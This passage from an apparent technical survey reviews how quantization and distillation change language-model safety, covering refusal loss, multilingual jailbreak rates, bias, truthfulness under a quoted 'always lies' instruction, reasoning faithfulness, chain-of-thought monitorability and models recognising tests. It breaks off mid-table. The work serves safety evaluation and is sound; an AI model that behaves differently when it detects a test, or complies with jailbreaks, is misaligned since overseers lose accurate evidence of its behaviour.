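The team also paid five people with linguistics degrees to label responses from four versions of Llama. The labelers judged 90.6% of the original's responses safe, compared with 90.8% for the 4-bit QUIK copy and 78.8% for the 2-bit QUIP# copy. The share judged unsafe rose from 7.4% in the original to 13.5% in the 2-bit copy, and the share of gibberish or repeated text rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. Broken output accounted for about half of the fall in safe responses. The automatic judge matched the human labels 92% of the time.

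### Korean and Arabic requests

Al Hakim and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five quantization methods. GPTQ and AWQ stored the weights at 4 bits. SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8() stored both weights and activations at 8 bits. SmoothQuant is static, meaning it sets its scales in advance, while FP8 and LLM.int8() are dynamic and compute some of their scales as the model runs.

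One copy, Gemma with SmoothQuant, produced only invalid or irrelevant text. Two automatic classifiers still gave it an attack success rate of 100%, so even a score that high can come from broken output rather than harmful help. For every other copy, the results on harmful English prompts changed by less than five points.

The losses in Korean and Arabic were larger. These are the shares of responses judged safe on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages:

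| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |

Testing only in English would have shown no loss of safety on this set in either Qwen copy. But the judge had a separate label for nonsense and unrelated answers, so some of the fall may come from lost fluency in Korean or Arabic rather than new harmful answers.

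Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods are more stable than static ones, but their dynamic methods used 8 bits and the two static methods that did worst used 4. SmoothQuant, a static 8-bit method, was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen, which suggests that the number of bits mattered more than when the scales were set.

As well as missing a real loss of refusal, a benchmark score can raise a false alarm. Quantizing Llama with GPTQ cut its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the attack success rate on 939 requests that models should refuse barely changed, from 6.1% to 6.7%.

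### Why the results conflict

Two of the models Kadadekar tested also appear in other studies, which found smaller changes. In Kadadekar's study, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell 14 points with AWQ and 19 with GPTQ. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, neither method changed any of the model's results on harmful English prompts by more than 2.5 points. Both teams started from the same model, so its size and safety training cannot explain the difference. AWQ apparently lowered Mistral-7B's refusal rate by about 57 points in Kadadekar's study but made the model only 1.7 points less safe in Kharinaev and colleagues' test, though the two teams may have used different releases of the model.

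**Serving software.** Kadadekar ran the baselines and the GGUF copies in Ollama, a program for running models on ordinary computers, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ copies in Transformers, a programming library. The software therefore changed along with the format, which could affect the results because software wraps each message in a chat template, the markers and fixed text that surrounded messages in the model's training. If the template is wrong, a model may not respond as it was trained to.

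Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) shows how much serving software can affect refusal. The unquantized Llama 3.2 1B, served in vLLM and TGI, refused only 54% of AdvBench requests and 50% of jailbreak prompts. Its 4-bit and 8-bit copies, served in Ollama, were safer despite the compression, refusing 88–95% and 92–98%. The chat template is the suspected cause, but the report does not prove it.

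The rates of 54% and 50% combine to 52% over the same mix of 100 blunt requests and 120 jailbreaks. In the comparison of formats, the 16-bit model in Ollama refused 93.6%, the AWQ copy 31.8% and the GPTQ copy 25.5%. If Transformers has the same effect as vLLM and TGI, the software would account for roughly 42 points of the loss and quantization for the other 20 to 26. Banterhearts did not include Transformers in the software comparison, so this split is only a possibility. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the software changed average safety scores by only 3 to 7 points, although those averages include tests of bias and truthfulness.

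The rise in quality also suggests that the software had an effect. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B gained 27 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference. Rounding the weights is unlikely to improve summaries that much, so a different template or response format is a more likely cause. Banterhearts suggests instead that the score rose because the copy was complying with harmful requests at length, but the quality tests used ordinary tasks. Running the 16-bit parent in Transformers as well would separate the effect of the software from that of quantization.

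The studies count failures differently. In Kadadekar's table, any response without a stock refusal phrase is a loss. Prasad and Pal count successful attacks, and Kharinaev and colleagues count unsafe responses. If a copy stops saying "I can't help" and instead gives vague or harmless advice, its refusal rate falls, but its attack success rate may not rise. This could explain much of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B. It cannot explain all of Kadadekar's results, because the AWQ and GPTQ copies of both Llama models still lost more than 20 points when a language model judged the responses.

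The measured loss of safety can depend on the prompts. AWQ made Llama-3.1-8B 0.6 points less safe on the original set of risky questions and 3.6 points less safe on the harder OpenSafetyMini questions. But QUIK lowered Mistral's score by about 8 points on both sets. Jailbreaks, which made up more than half of Kadadekar's harmful prompts, may expose other weaknesses. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, a 2024 study by Belkhiter and co-workers found that quantization made one 13-billion-weight model better at resisting attacks developed on other models but worse at resisting direct ones. Hard prompts can't fully explain the losses, though, because Kadadekar's Llama copies also lost many refusals of AdvBench's blunt requests, which should be easy.

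**Model size.** Measured by phrase search, losses in Kadadekar's study were largest for the 1-billion-weight Llama and smaller at 3 and 7 billion. By the judge's figures, however, Mistral-7B apparently lost the most. Small models tend to lose more general ability when quantized, and SmolLM3-3B is small, so size may well contribute. But these studies do not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training and in how they respond to a change of software.

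Weakly trained refusals may be easier to lose. Prasad and Pal's worst case fits this idea, because that model was the least safe before quantization. Llama 3.2 1B does not fit, because it refused every harmful request before quantization, by the judge's labels, yet the refusal rates of its 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies fell by 37 and 44 points. A high refusal rate may not show how firmly a model refuses, because at temperature 0 a model that barely prefers refusing will still refuse every time.

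Phi-2 is a poor test of whether safety training survives quantization. Banterhearts lists it as trained with human feedback, but Microsoft described it in 2023 as a base model trained without it. Its refusals probably came from examples in its training text. After GPTQ, the most common opening of its responses changed from an apology to what looks like the start of a worksheet answer, so it may have stopped treating the prompt as a request.

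**Calibration.** GGUF copies kept most of their refusals while AWQ and GPTQ copies lost many, as we would expect if calibration on ordinary text reduces refusals. But the software also differed between these two groups, so it could be the cause instead. Al Hakim and colleagues used the calibration data from the original methods and found little loss in English, so calibration on ordinary text does not always reduce refusals. It might still explain the larger losses in Korean and Arabic if the calibration text was mostly English. Testing this would require copies that differ only in their calibration text, which neither Kadadekar nor Al Hakim and colleagues made.

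### Which claims survive

Kadadekar's main claim holds even if software caused much of the damage. Several copies, as he ran them, had good quality scores even though their refusal rates had fallen by more than 20 points, according to the judge's labels. A tester who checked only quality would have approved them. It is still uncertain how much of the loss came from rounding the weights.

Teams other than Banterhearts made AWQ copies with little loss, and Al Hakim and colleagues' GPTQ copies did well in English. These results contradict the broader claim in Banterhearts' report that nobody should use AWQ or GPTQ where safety matters. But 4-bit weights are not always harmless, as the results for SmolLM3-3B and the results in Korean and Arabic show.

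The finding that refusal changes little at 5 bits and above is credible for GGUF files run in Ollama, because the software stayed the same. It is based on six models and a few hundred prompts per copy, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. It also does not cover quantizing the cache. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals when run in vLLM with a common 8-bit floating-point cache format, about 150 times the loss with a simulated 8-bit cache that had evenly spaced steps.

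There is much less evidence on models above 30 billion weights. Two of the earlier studies listed by Kharinaev and colleagues included models of about 70 billion weights, but they used multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, bias and similar topics. Xu and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion weights on harmful requests, but they quantized the cache, not the weights. In their tests, the point at which refusals began to collapse ranged from 6 bits in Qwen to 2 bits in Gemma, and no single setting was safe for every model. Large models usually keep their general abilities better at 4 bits than small ones do, but this doesn't show that they also keep their refusals.

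A developer releasing a model in 4-bit form can simulate the rounding during training so the model can adapt, and can run the safety tests on the same weights that users will get. Tests of copies that someone else rounded later are weak evidence about such a model. But Al Hakim and colleagues report that earlier studies found training with simulated rounding more likely to weaken safety than rounding afterwards, and even harmless training data can wear away refusals. If the developer never releases a full-precision version, outside testers cannot compare the two and must judge the 4-bit model against a fixed standard.

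## What quantization does to honesty, bias and readable reasoning

A quantized model can still refuse harmful requests but become less truthful, more prone to stereotypes or harder to oversee. Researchers have compared the truthfulness and bias of many models with those of their quantized copies, but they have hardly begun to test the behavior that overseers rely on.

### True and false statements

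In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They compared the originals with 4-bit copies made by AWQ and GPTQ and with 2-bit copies made by AQLM. There were three kinds of test:

- Logic: the model labels simple statements true or false, such as which country a city is in. Some are plain, some negated, and some join two claims with "and" or "or".
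- Common sense: the model labels 4,450 statements true or false, many of them ambiguous or controversial.
- Popular misconceptions: the model answers the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, both as multiple choice and in its own words.

These are some of the accuracies, in percent, on the true-or-false tests:

| Version | Plain | Negated | "And" | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 77.0 |
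| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit AWQ | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2-bit AQLM | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 96.3 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit AWQ | 94.1 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | 95.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 2-bit AQLM | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 75.4 |

Most 4-bit copies stayed within a few points of the original. The AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B was the exception, losing 18 points on "and" statements, while the GPTQ copy of the same model had no such loss. At 2 bits, the large model kept much more of its accuracy than the small one. The number of bits alone did not determine the result, because another 2-bit AQLM copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which encodes its groups of weights differently, still got 92.0% of negated statements right. (The paper's discussion section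 attributes the collapse to that other copy, but the results table shows the reverse.) The "or" statements are little use for comparing small models, since three of the four smaller originals scored only 56% to 61% on them.

On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B chose the best answer 38.6% of the time. Its 4-bit copies scored about 36.4%, which is about 18 fewer questions, and its 2-bit copies scored 31% to 32%.

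The free-response version is harder to interpret. GPT-4o labeled 60.1% of the original's answers truthful and between 56.2% and 59.7% of the copies' answers. But a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by always answering "I have no comment", so GPT-4o also labeled whether each answer was informative. Fu and colleagues multiplied the two rates, and one of the 2-bit copies scored 26.4 against the original's 16.5 because it gave informative answers more often. If a model's truthful answers are mostly evasive, the share of its answers that are both truthful and informative could be much lower than this product. A tester should count the answers that are both.

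### Instructions to lie

Fu and colleagues also tested three types of instruction before the true-or-false questions. One told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one read "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." Five rewordings of each brought the total to 18 prompts. The honest and neutral prompts produced stable, mostly accurate answers, while the deceptive ones made accuracy vary widely and often led to false answers.

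Deceptive prompts had the same effect on the quantized models as on the full-precision originals. The abstract is right that quantized models are very susceptible to misleading prompts, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to quantization. It is also an odd test of honesty, because a model that gives a false answer when told to is following instructions. A quantized copy too damaged to follow the instruction would appear more honest than the original if it answered correctly.

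Fu and colleagues tested whether a lying model still represented the truth internally. They recorded its activations just before it answered, trained a linear classifier to tell true statements from false ones on five topics, and tested the classifier on a sixth. In Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ copy, the classifier was nearly 100% accurate in the upper layers, whether the prompt asked for honesty or lies. The false answers therefore didn't come from lost knowledge. When the researchers say such a model "knows" the truth, they mean only that a linear classifier can read it from the activations. The result doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

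### Flipped answers behind a stable bias score

Bias tests often use multiple choice. A typical item in BBQ, the best-known set, mentions two people from different social groups and asks which one did something, such as forgetting an appointment. In the ambiguous half of the test, the text doesn't give enough information to decide, so the right answer is "unknown".

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, combined BBQ with 12 other datasets into PostTrainingBiasBench. Nine of the datasets have fixed answer options and four use free-text answers. They tested ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, along with five quantized copies of each, and collected 5.1 million responses.

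About 11% of the average bias scores changed significantly after a correction for the number of tests, and increases were about as common as decreases. Even where the average had not changed significantly, 13–14% of answers on BBQ and on a word-association test flipped between biased and unbiased, as did 21% on a set of multi-turn conversations.

The 21% figure is less reliable than the others. On the free-text datasets, a classifier called Llama Guard 3 labeled which responses were biased. Hua and colleagues checked it and found that it reported too many changes on some datasets, where only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real. They didn't need a classifier on the fixed-option datasets, because they took the option with the highest average token probability as the model's answer.

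As Dutta and colleagues had found for general benchmarks, answers flipped mostly where the model was unsure. The least certain answers flipped 10–20% of the time on most datasets, and the most certain ones usually less than 2%. When the team trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause of flipping. Simple 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the average scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

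An average can also hide opposite changes for different groups. The abstract gives a range from 14.1% less bias for some groups to 18.6% more for others, and the introduction wrongly attributes both extremes to the same model. The 14.1% fall is for short people in a GPTQ copy of the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, and the 18.6% rise is for men in a 4-bit copy of the half-billion-weight version. Averaged over all the copies of the larger model, biased answers fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. That gap is still large, but the team picked it out of many combinations of group and model, where chance alone would produce some wide gaps.

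### Losing the answer "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, used BBQ to follow one behavior as precision falls. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits on 12,148 ambiguous questions, with five samples per question. Then they took the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer and counted how many drew it at least once from each copy:

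| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Even an identical copy could show some new bias by this count, but probably not much. There were few questions that the 16-bit models answered with a stereotype only some of the time, and the 8-bit copies show less than 1% new bias. The losses at 3 bits are therefore real, and perplexity would not have predicted them well. At 3 bits, Mistral's perplexity rose by only 10.2% and Phi's by 83.3%, but the two models had similar shares of newly stereotyped answers.

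The average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which name the other person, must therefore have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression makes models less able to admit uncertainty, so they fall back on stereotypes from their early training. Their averages support the loss of "unknown" but not the return to stereotypes, because the lost answers split almost evenly between the two people, as they would if the compressed models had started to guess.

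They also report a much larger effect, which they call amplification, on questions where the 16-bit model already gave stereotyped answers. Its average size, measured by Cohen's *h*, is 0.742, against 0.179 for all questions. But the rates they give for the questions with the strongest bias fell from 0.958 to 0.706, which corresponds to an *h* of about 0.73. The "amplification" therefore appears to be mostly a reduction in stereotyped answers.

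A bias score can also improve because a model answers "unknown" more often. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) examines bias and abstention together, using five wordings of each prompt. Reporting the shares of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers would show whether a copy had become more biased, more cautious or just more random.

### Stereotypes in longer answers

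*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models would challenge stereotypes in their own words, which multiple-choice tests can't show. It covered Qwen3.6-27B at eight precisions, Gemma-4-31B at six, and Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model that another company trained from Qwen3.6-27B. One set of prompts, MBTP, has 320 requests for advice, stories and posts about social groups, in eight languages. The other, CEB, has 160 article openings, each starting from a stereotype, for the model to continue. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini judged the answers.

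The names of compressed files did not reliably indicate their precision. Two "3-bit" files stored an average of 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight because they kept some parts of the model at higher precision. A study that groups copies by label can therefore mix quite different levels of compression.

Models often endorsed stereotypes on the MBTP requests at every precision. By Claude's labels, Qwen did so in 29.5% of answers at full precision, 30.5% at 5.24 bits and 31.9% at 2.79 bits. By Gemini's labels, the figures were 27.1%, 26.3% and 28.8%. Almost all of the endorsement was therefore present before quantization, and a tester who looked only at the quantized copy could easily have blamed compression for it. The two judges' labels also differed on the direction of some changes. For the most compressed Gemma, endorsement rose by 2.4 points by Claude's labels and fell by 3.6 by Gemini's.

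The article openings gave clearer results. Ferrara calls an answer a rebuttal if it challenges, corrects or declines to continue the stereotype. At full precision, 85.6% of Qwen's answers and 63.4% of Gemma's were rebuttals. An echo is an answer that only repeats the opening. The table gives changes from full precision, in percentage points.

| Model | Bits per weight | Rebuttals (Claude) | Share of echoes | Endorsement (Claude) | Endorsement (Gemini) |
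|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.24 | +1.4 | 0.1% | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen | 2.79 | −24.8 | 26.1% | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | 2.27 | −53.7 | 53.0% | +0.3 | −7.5 |
| Bonsai | 1.13 | −28.4 | 5.6% | +20.4 | +17.4 |
| Gemma | 4.01 | +4.4 | 0.0% | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | 2.22 | −27.6 | 0.1% | +16.9 | +5.0 |

The rebuttal rate fell by no more than about a point in any copy at 4 bits or more, but it fell sharply in every copy below 2.8 bits. The two damaged Qwen copies mostly stopped writing, while Bonsai and the 2.22-bit Gemma often elaborated on the stereotype. Endorsement of the stereotype rose sharply for Bonsai by both judges' labels, but the rise for Gemma was three times as large by Claude's labels as by Gemini's.

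Standard safety checks gave little sign of this. The 2.79-bit Qwen refused 98.4% of harmful requests, against 99.3% at full precision, and its BBQ accuracy stayed at 95.9%, although a quarter of its articles were echoes. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of harmful requests but declined to continue only 2.9% of the articles, compared with 26.1% for its parent, so a model can evidently lose one kind of refusal while keeping another. The checks did detect some damage, such as a 7.7-point drop in Bonsai's BBQ accuracy, but they measured other behaviors and the changes were much smaller.

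The absolute levels in this study are less reliable than the changes. One person labeled 80 of the articles, and Ferrara estimates from those labels that 47% of answers were rebuttals, compared with 76% by Claude's count. A judge's results can also change over time. When Ferrara regenerated Bonsai's articles and had them judged again, Claude's estimate of the rise in endorsement fell from 20.4 points to 19.5, but Gemini's fell from 17.4 to 9.5, probably because the software that sends answers to Gemini had been updated.

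These results seem to conflict with the many flips that Hua and colleagues found at 4 bits. Sampling may partly explain the difference. Ferrara drew five answers to each MBTP request. For 9% to 13% of requests, moderate quantization changed whether any of Qwen's five answers endorsed the stereotype, which is no more than he would expect from resampling the same model. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable answer, so any flip had to come from the change of precision. If users get sampled answers, many of those flips are close calls that would vary between attempts anyway. Ferrara's models were also larger, at 27 and 31 billion weights. He tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so his results don't show where in that range the damage begins.

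### Whether the stated reasons are still the real ones

An overseer who reads a model's reasoning needs it to be both faithful and monitorable. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes these two properties. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what shaped the answer. It is monitorable if a person or program reading it can detect a particular behavior, such as cheating on a task, which can be possible even when the reasoning is incomplete.

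Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, made the closest direct comparison of faithfulness. They asked six Llama and Qwen models, and 4-bit and 8-bit copies of each, to reason step by step. Their main test works like the planted-hint test, with biased examples in the prompt as the hint, and counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't reflect their influence. These are some of the shares of faithful explanations when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another:

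| Model | Original | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2% | 86.2% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0% | 41.8% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.6% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 52.6% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Llama3-70B | 87.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% | 77.0% |

Faithfulness fell by an average of 3.4 points across all quantized copies and three datasets, which the team calls moderate. More than half of that fall comes from one copy, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, which lost between 45 and 58 points on each dataset. Without it, the average loss would be about 1.6 points. Most quantized copies gave explanations about as faithful as those of the original models. The number of bits did not predict the size of the loss, since the 8-bit version of Llama3-70B lost more than either 4-bit version in the table.

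The outlying copy's explanations may not have become less faithful. Its score improved from 0.819 to 0.895 on a second measure, which compares the parts of the prompt that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation (1 is perfect agreement). The main results also don't separate how often the added examples influenced the model's answer from how often its explanation mentioned that influence.

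Wang and colleagues also had 48 people rate explanations from three of the Qwen models. The raters found the original models' explanations up to 8.5% more coherent and trustworthy. Language models' ratings did not track the human ones, so they would have been a poor substitute. But people can rate how convincing an explanation is without knowing whether it is true, and a convincing but unfaithful explanation is worse for oversight than a clumsy one.

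The models in that study are ordinary chat models prompted to think aloud. For models trained to reason at length, the best evidence is about how much they reason and how that reasoning proceeds. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, 3-bit AWQ raised the average reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model on competition mathematics from 5,200 tokens to 23,400, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. The quantized model reached the right answer while reasoning and then abandoned it in 139 of its 265 errors, compared with 19 of the original's 72. At 4 bits, with activations unquantized, accuracy and length stayed close to the original's, and larger models were less affected even at 3 bits.

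A monitor reading the 3-bit copy's reasoning would have to search more than four times as much text, much of it the model reconsidering what it had already written. The extra text could make misconduct harder to find or produce more false alarms, but it could also give the monitor more evidence. The experiment can't show which of these effects would occur, because the tasks gave the model nothing to hide.

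### An experiment on monitorability

No published study seems to have compared how well a monitor can detect misconduct in the reasoning of a parent model and its quantized copy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* examined the effects of longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and pretraining, but not compression.

The materials for such a study exist. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposed three kinds of test, based on changing something in the prompt, on how the model carries out a task, and on properties of the result. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score, g-mean². This is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

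The experiment would quantize an open reasoning model to 8, 4 and 3 bits. All versions, including the original, should run in the same software with the same chat template. A single full-precision monitor would score the reasoning from every version, with the version labels hidden. Running the original model twice would show how much the score varies without compression.

A copy may misbehave on different tasks from its parent, and those tasks may be easier or harder for the monitor. The tester should therefore also compare scores on the tasks where both versions misbehaved. Lost ability and longer text are the other likely confounders. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) shows one way to handle them. It varies how many times a model repeats its internal computation, then checks whether changes in success rate or reasoning length could explain the changes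 in monitorability. It finds no significant correlation with either.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a simpler measure that would be useful as an early warning. It scores whether a person can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the answer (coverage). Neither score would detect a well-written but false account, so they could not replace the main experiment.

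### Whether a copy recognizes tests

There also seems to be no direct test of whether quantization changes a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Such recognition has already spoiled at least one evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

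Related findings are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that larger models are better at recognizing tests, so quantization might weaken this ability if it makes a model less capable. It also cites evidence that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and that recognizing a test and acting on it are separate abilities. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) examined whether models can tell that they are quantized and found that they cannot. A classifier used to distinguish text from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This suggests that ordinary answers carry few traces of quantization, but it doesn't show how a quantized model reacts to a test.

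A suitable experiment would measure separately whether the models recognize tests and how they behave. The tester would collect transcripts of tests and of real use, ask the parent and the copy to classify each one, and calculate an AUC for each model. Then both models would receive the same harmful requests in a benchmark setting and in ordinary conversation. Suppose the parent refuses 95% of the requests in the benchmark setting and 88% in conversation, and the copy refuses 88% in both. The benchmark would show a loss of seven points even though the copy was as safe as its parent in ordinary use. If the copy instead refused 95% in the benchmark setting and 80% in conversation, the benchmark would not detect the eight-point loss in conversation.

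## What distillation passes on and what it loses

The natural reference for a quantized copy is its parent model, while a distilled student usually has two references, the teacher and the student before distillation. Testers can compare the student with the teacher to see whether it can replace the teacher, which matters to someone swapping a large model for a small one, and with the student before distillation to see what distillation changed.

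The two comparisons can produce very different results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three smaller chat models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. They then measured how often the models responded unsafely to harmful prompts in ten languages. The teacher's rate was 3.1%.

| Student | Before | After | Change, in points | Gap to teacher, in points |
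|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | +16.6 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | +1.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | +2.6 | 5.2 |

The Llama student is much less safe than its teacher, but most of that gap existed before distillation. Distillation caused nearly all of the gap between the Gemma student and its teacher. A tester who compared each student only with its teacher would have blamed distillation for both gaps.

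Neither comparison separates the effect of a particular teacher from the effect of further training in general. Separating them requires a control student with the same starting model, prompts and settings but a different teacher.

If engineers make the student by pruning the teacher, the teacher is also the student's starting point, so the two references are the same. If the student starts from a model with no safety training, that model refuses very little, so the useful comparison is with the teacher or a fixed standard.

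### Lost refusals after harmless training

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights into smaller chat models from the same families. They trained the smaller models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Half of the training signal came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's token probabilities.

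They trained two versions of each student, one with the chat template around the text and one without it, and then tested all of them with the template. The table gives attack success rates in percent on two sets of harmful requests. Utility is the average overlap in wording with reference answers on four sets of ordinary instructions, and higher is better.

| Student | Training format | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Utility |
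|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before distillation | 12.2 | 26.7 | 19.8 |
| | No template | 29.8 | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| | Chat template | 39.8 | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Before distillation | 11.6 | 16.0 | 22.4 |
| | No template | 14.3 | 19.2 | 23.6 |
| | Chat template | 19.6 | 51.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before distillation | 17.7 | 36.3 | 22.5 |
| | No template | 17.8 | 34.9 | 24.0 |
| | Chat template | 30.8 | 41.0 | 29.0 |

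With the chat template, all three student models got better at following ordinary instructions but also complied with more harmful ones. A developer who tracked only utility would have seen steady progress. The choice of safety benchmark also matters, because Llama's safety dropped most on HarmBench and Gemma's dropped most on SORRY-Bench.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the loss. To test this, they gave the teacher and the student different formats:

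| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | No template | 29.8 | 19.2 |
| No template | Chat template | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Chat template | No template | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Chat template | Chat template | 39.8 | 51.4 |

These results don't fit the conclusion well. Switching the student to the chat template raises Llama's rate by 28 points when the teacher also uses it, but lowers the rate by 16 points when the teacher doesn't. For Gemma, the same switch raises the rate by 34 points when the teacher uses the template and lowers it by about one when it doesn't. The effect of the student's template therefore depends on the teacher's (a statistical interaction). Gemma lost many refusals only when teacher and student both used the chat template, while Llama lost many whenever their formats matched.

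One possible explanation is that a teacher reading a different format gives probabilities that fit the student's text less well, so the student changes less. If so, students with mismatched formats should also have gained less utility, but the comparison includes only their safety scores.

Mixing the formats helped a little. When half of Gemma's training examples used the chat template, its utility rose to 29.6, almost the full gain, and its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 38.9%. For Llama, the same mixture gave a HarmBench rate of 23.1%, lower than the rate after training with no template.

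Training without the template also looks safer than it is, because the main tests used the template. When Budathoki and colleagues also left it out of the test, the SORRY-Bench rate for the Gemma student trained without it rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0%, and Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the template, so a tester should try both formats.

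The team also measured whether each student still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally the same way as before. This separation was almost unchanged in the Llama student trained without the template, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, even though the student's HarmBench rate had risen by 17.6 points.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The teachers in that experiment were ordinary chat models, and the students lost refusals anyway. A faulty teacher creates another risk, because it can pass on its fault through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and co-workers demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure:

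1. Tell a model that it loves cats, and have it write number sequences.
2. Remove any sequence with a visible reference to cats.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples.
4. Ask the trained copy 50 questions such as what its favorite animal is, and count how often it shows the trait.

The student can acquire the teacher's preference even when it is trained only on numbers the teacher generated. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that this happens most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model. This is probably because the preference slightly shifts which numbers the teacher generates, and a student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate that shift by changing in the same way the teacher did.

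König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a safety fault passes to a student. They weakened the refusals of a Qwen and a Llama chat model to several degrees, had each version answer the same harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of answers. A control student learned from the unweakened teacher's answers. The transfer ratio compares the damage to the student with the damage to the teacher, using attack success rates:

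τ = (student of weakened teacher − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

For the most weakened Qwen teacher, τ = (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61, so the student picked up about 61% of the teacher's loss of safety. These are the rates, in percent, on 100 harmful requests:

| Weakening | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | τ | Llama teacher | Llama student | τ |
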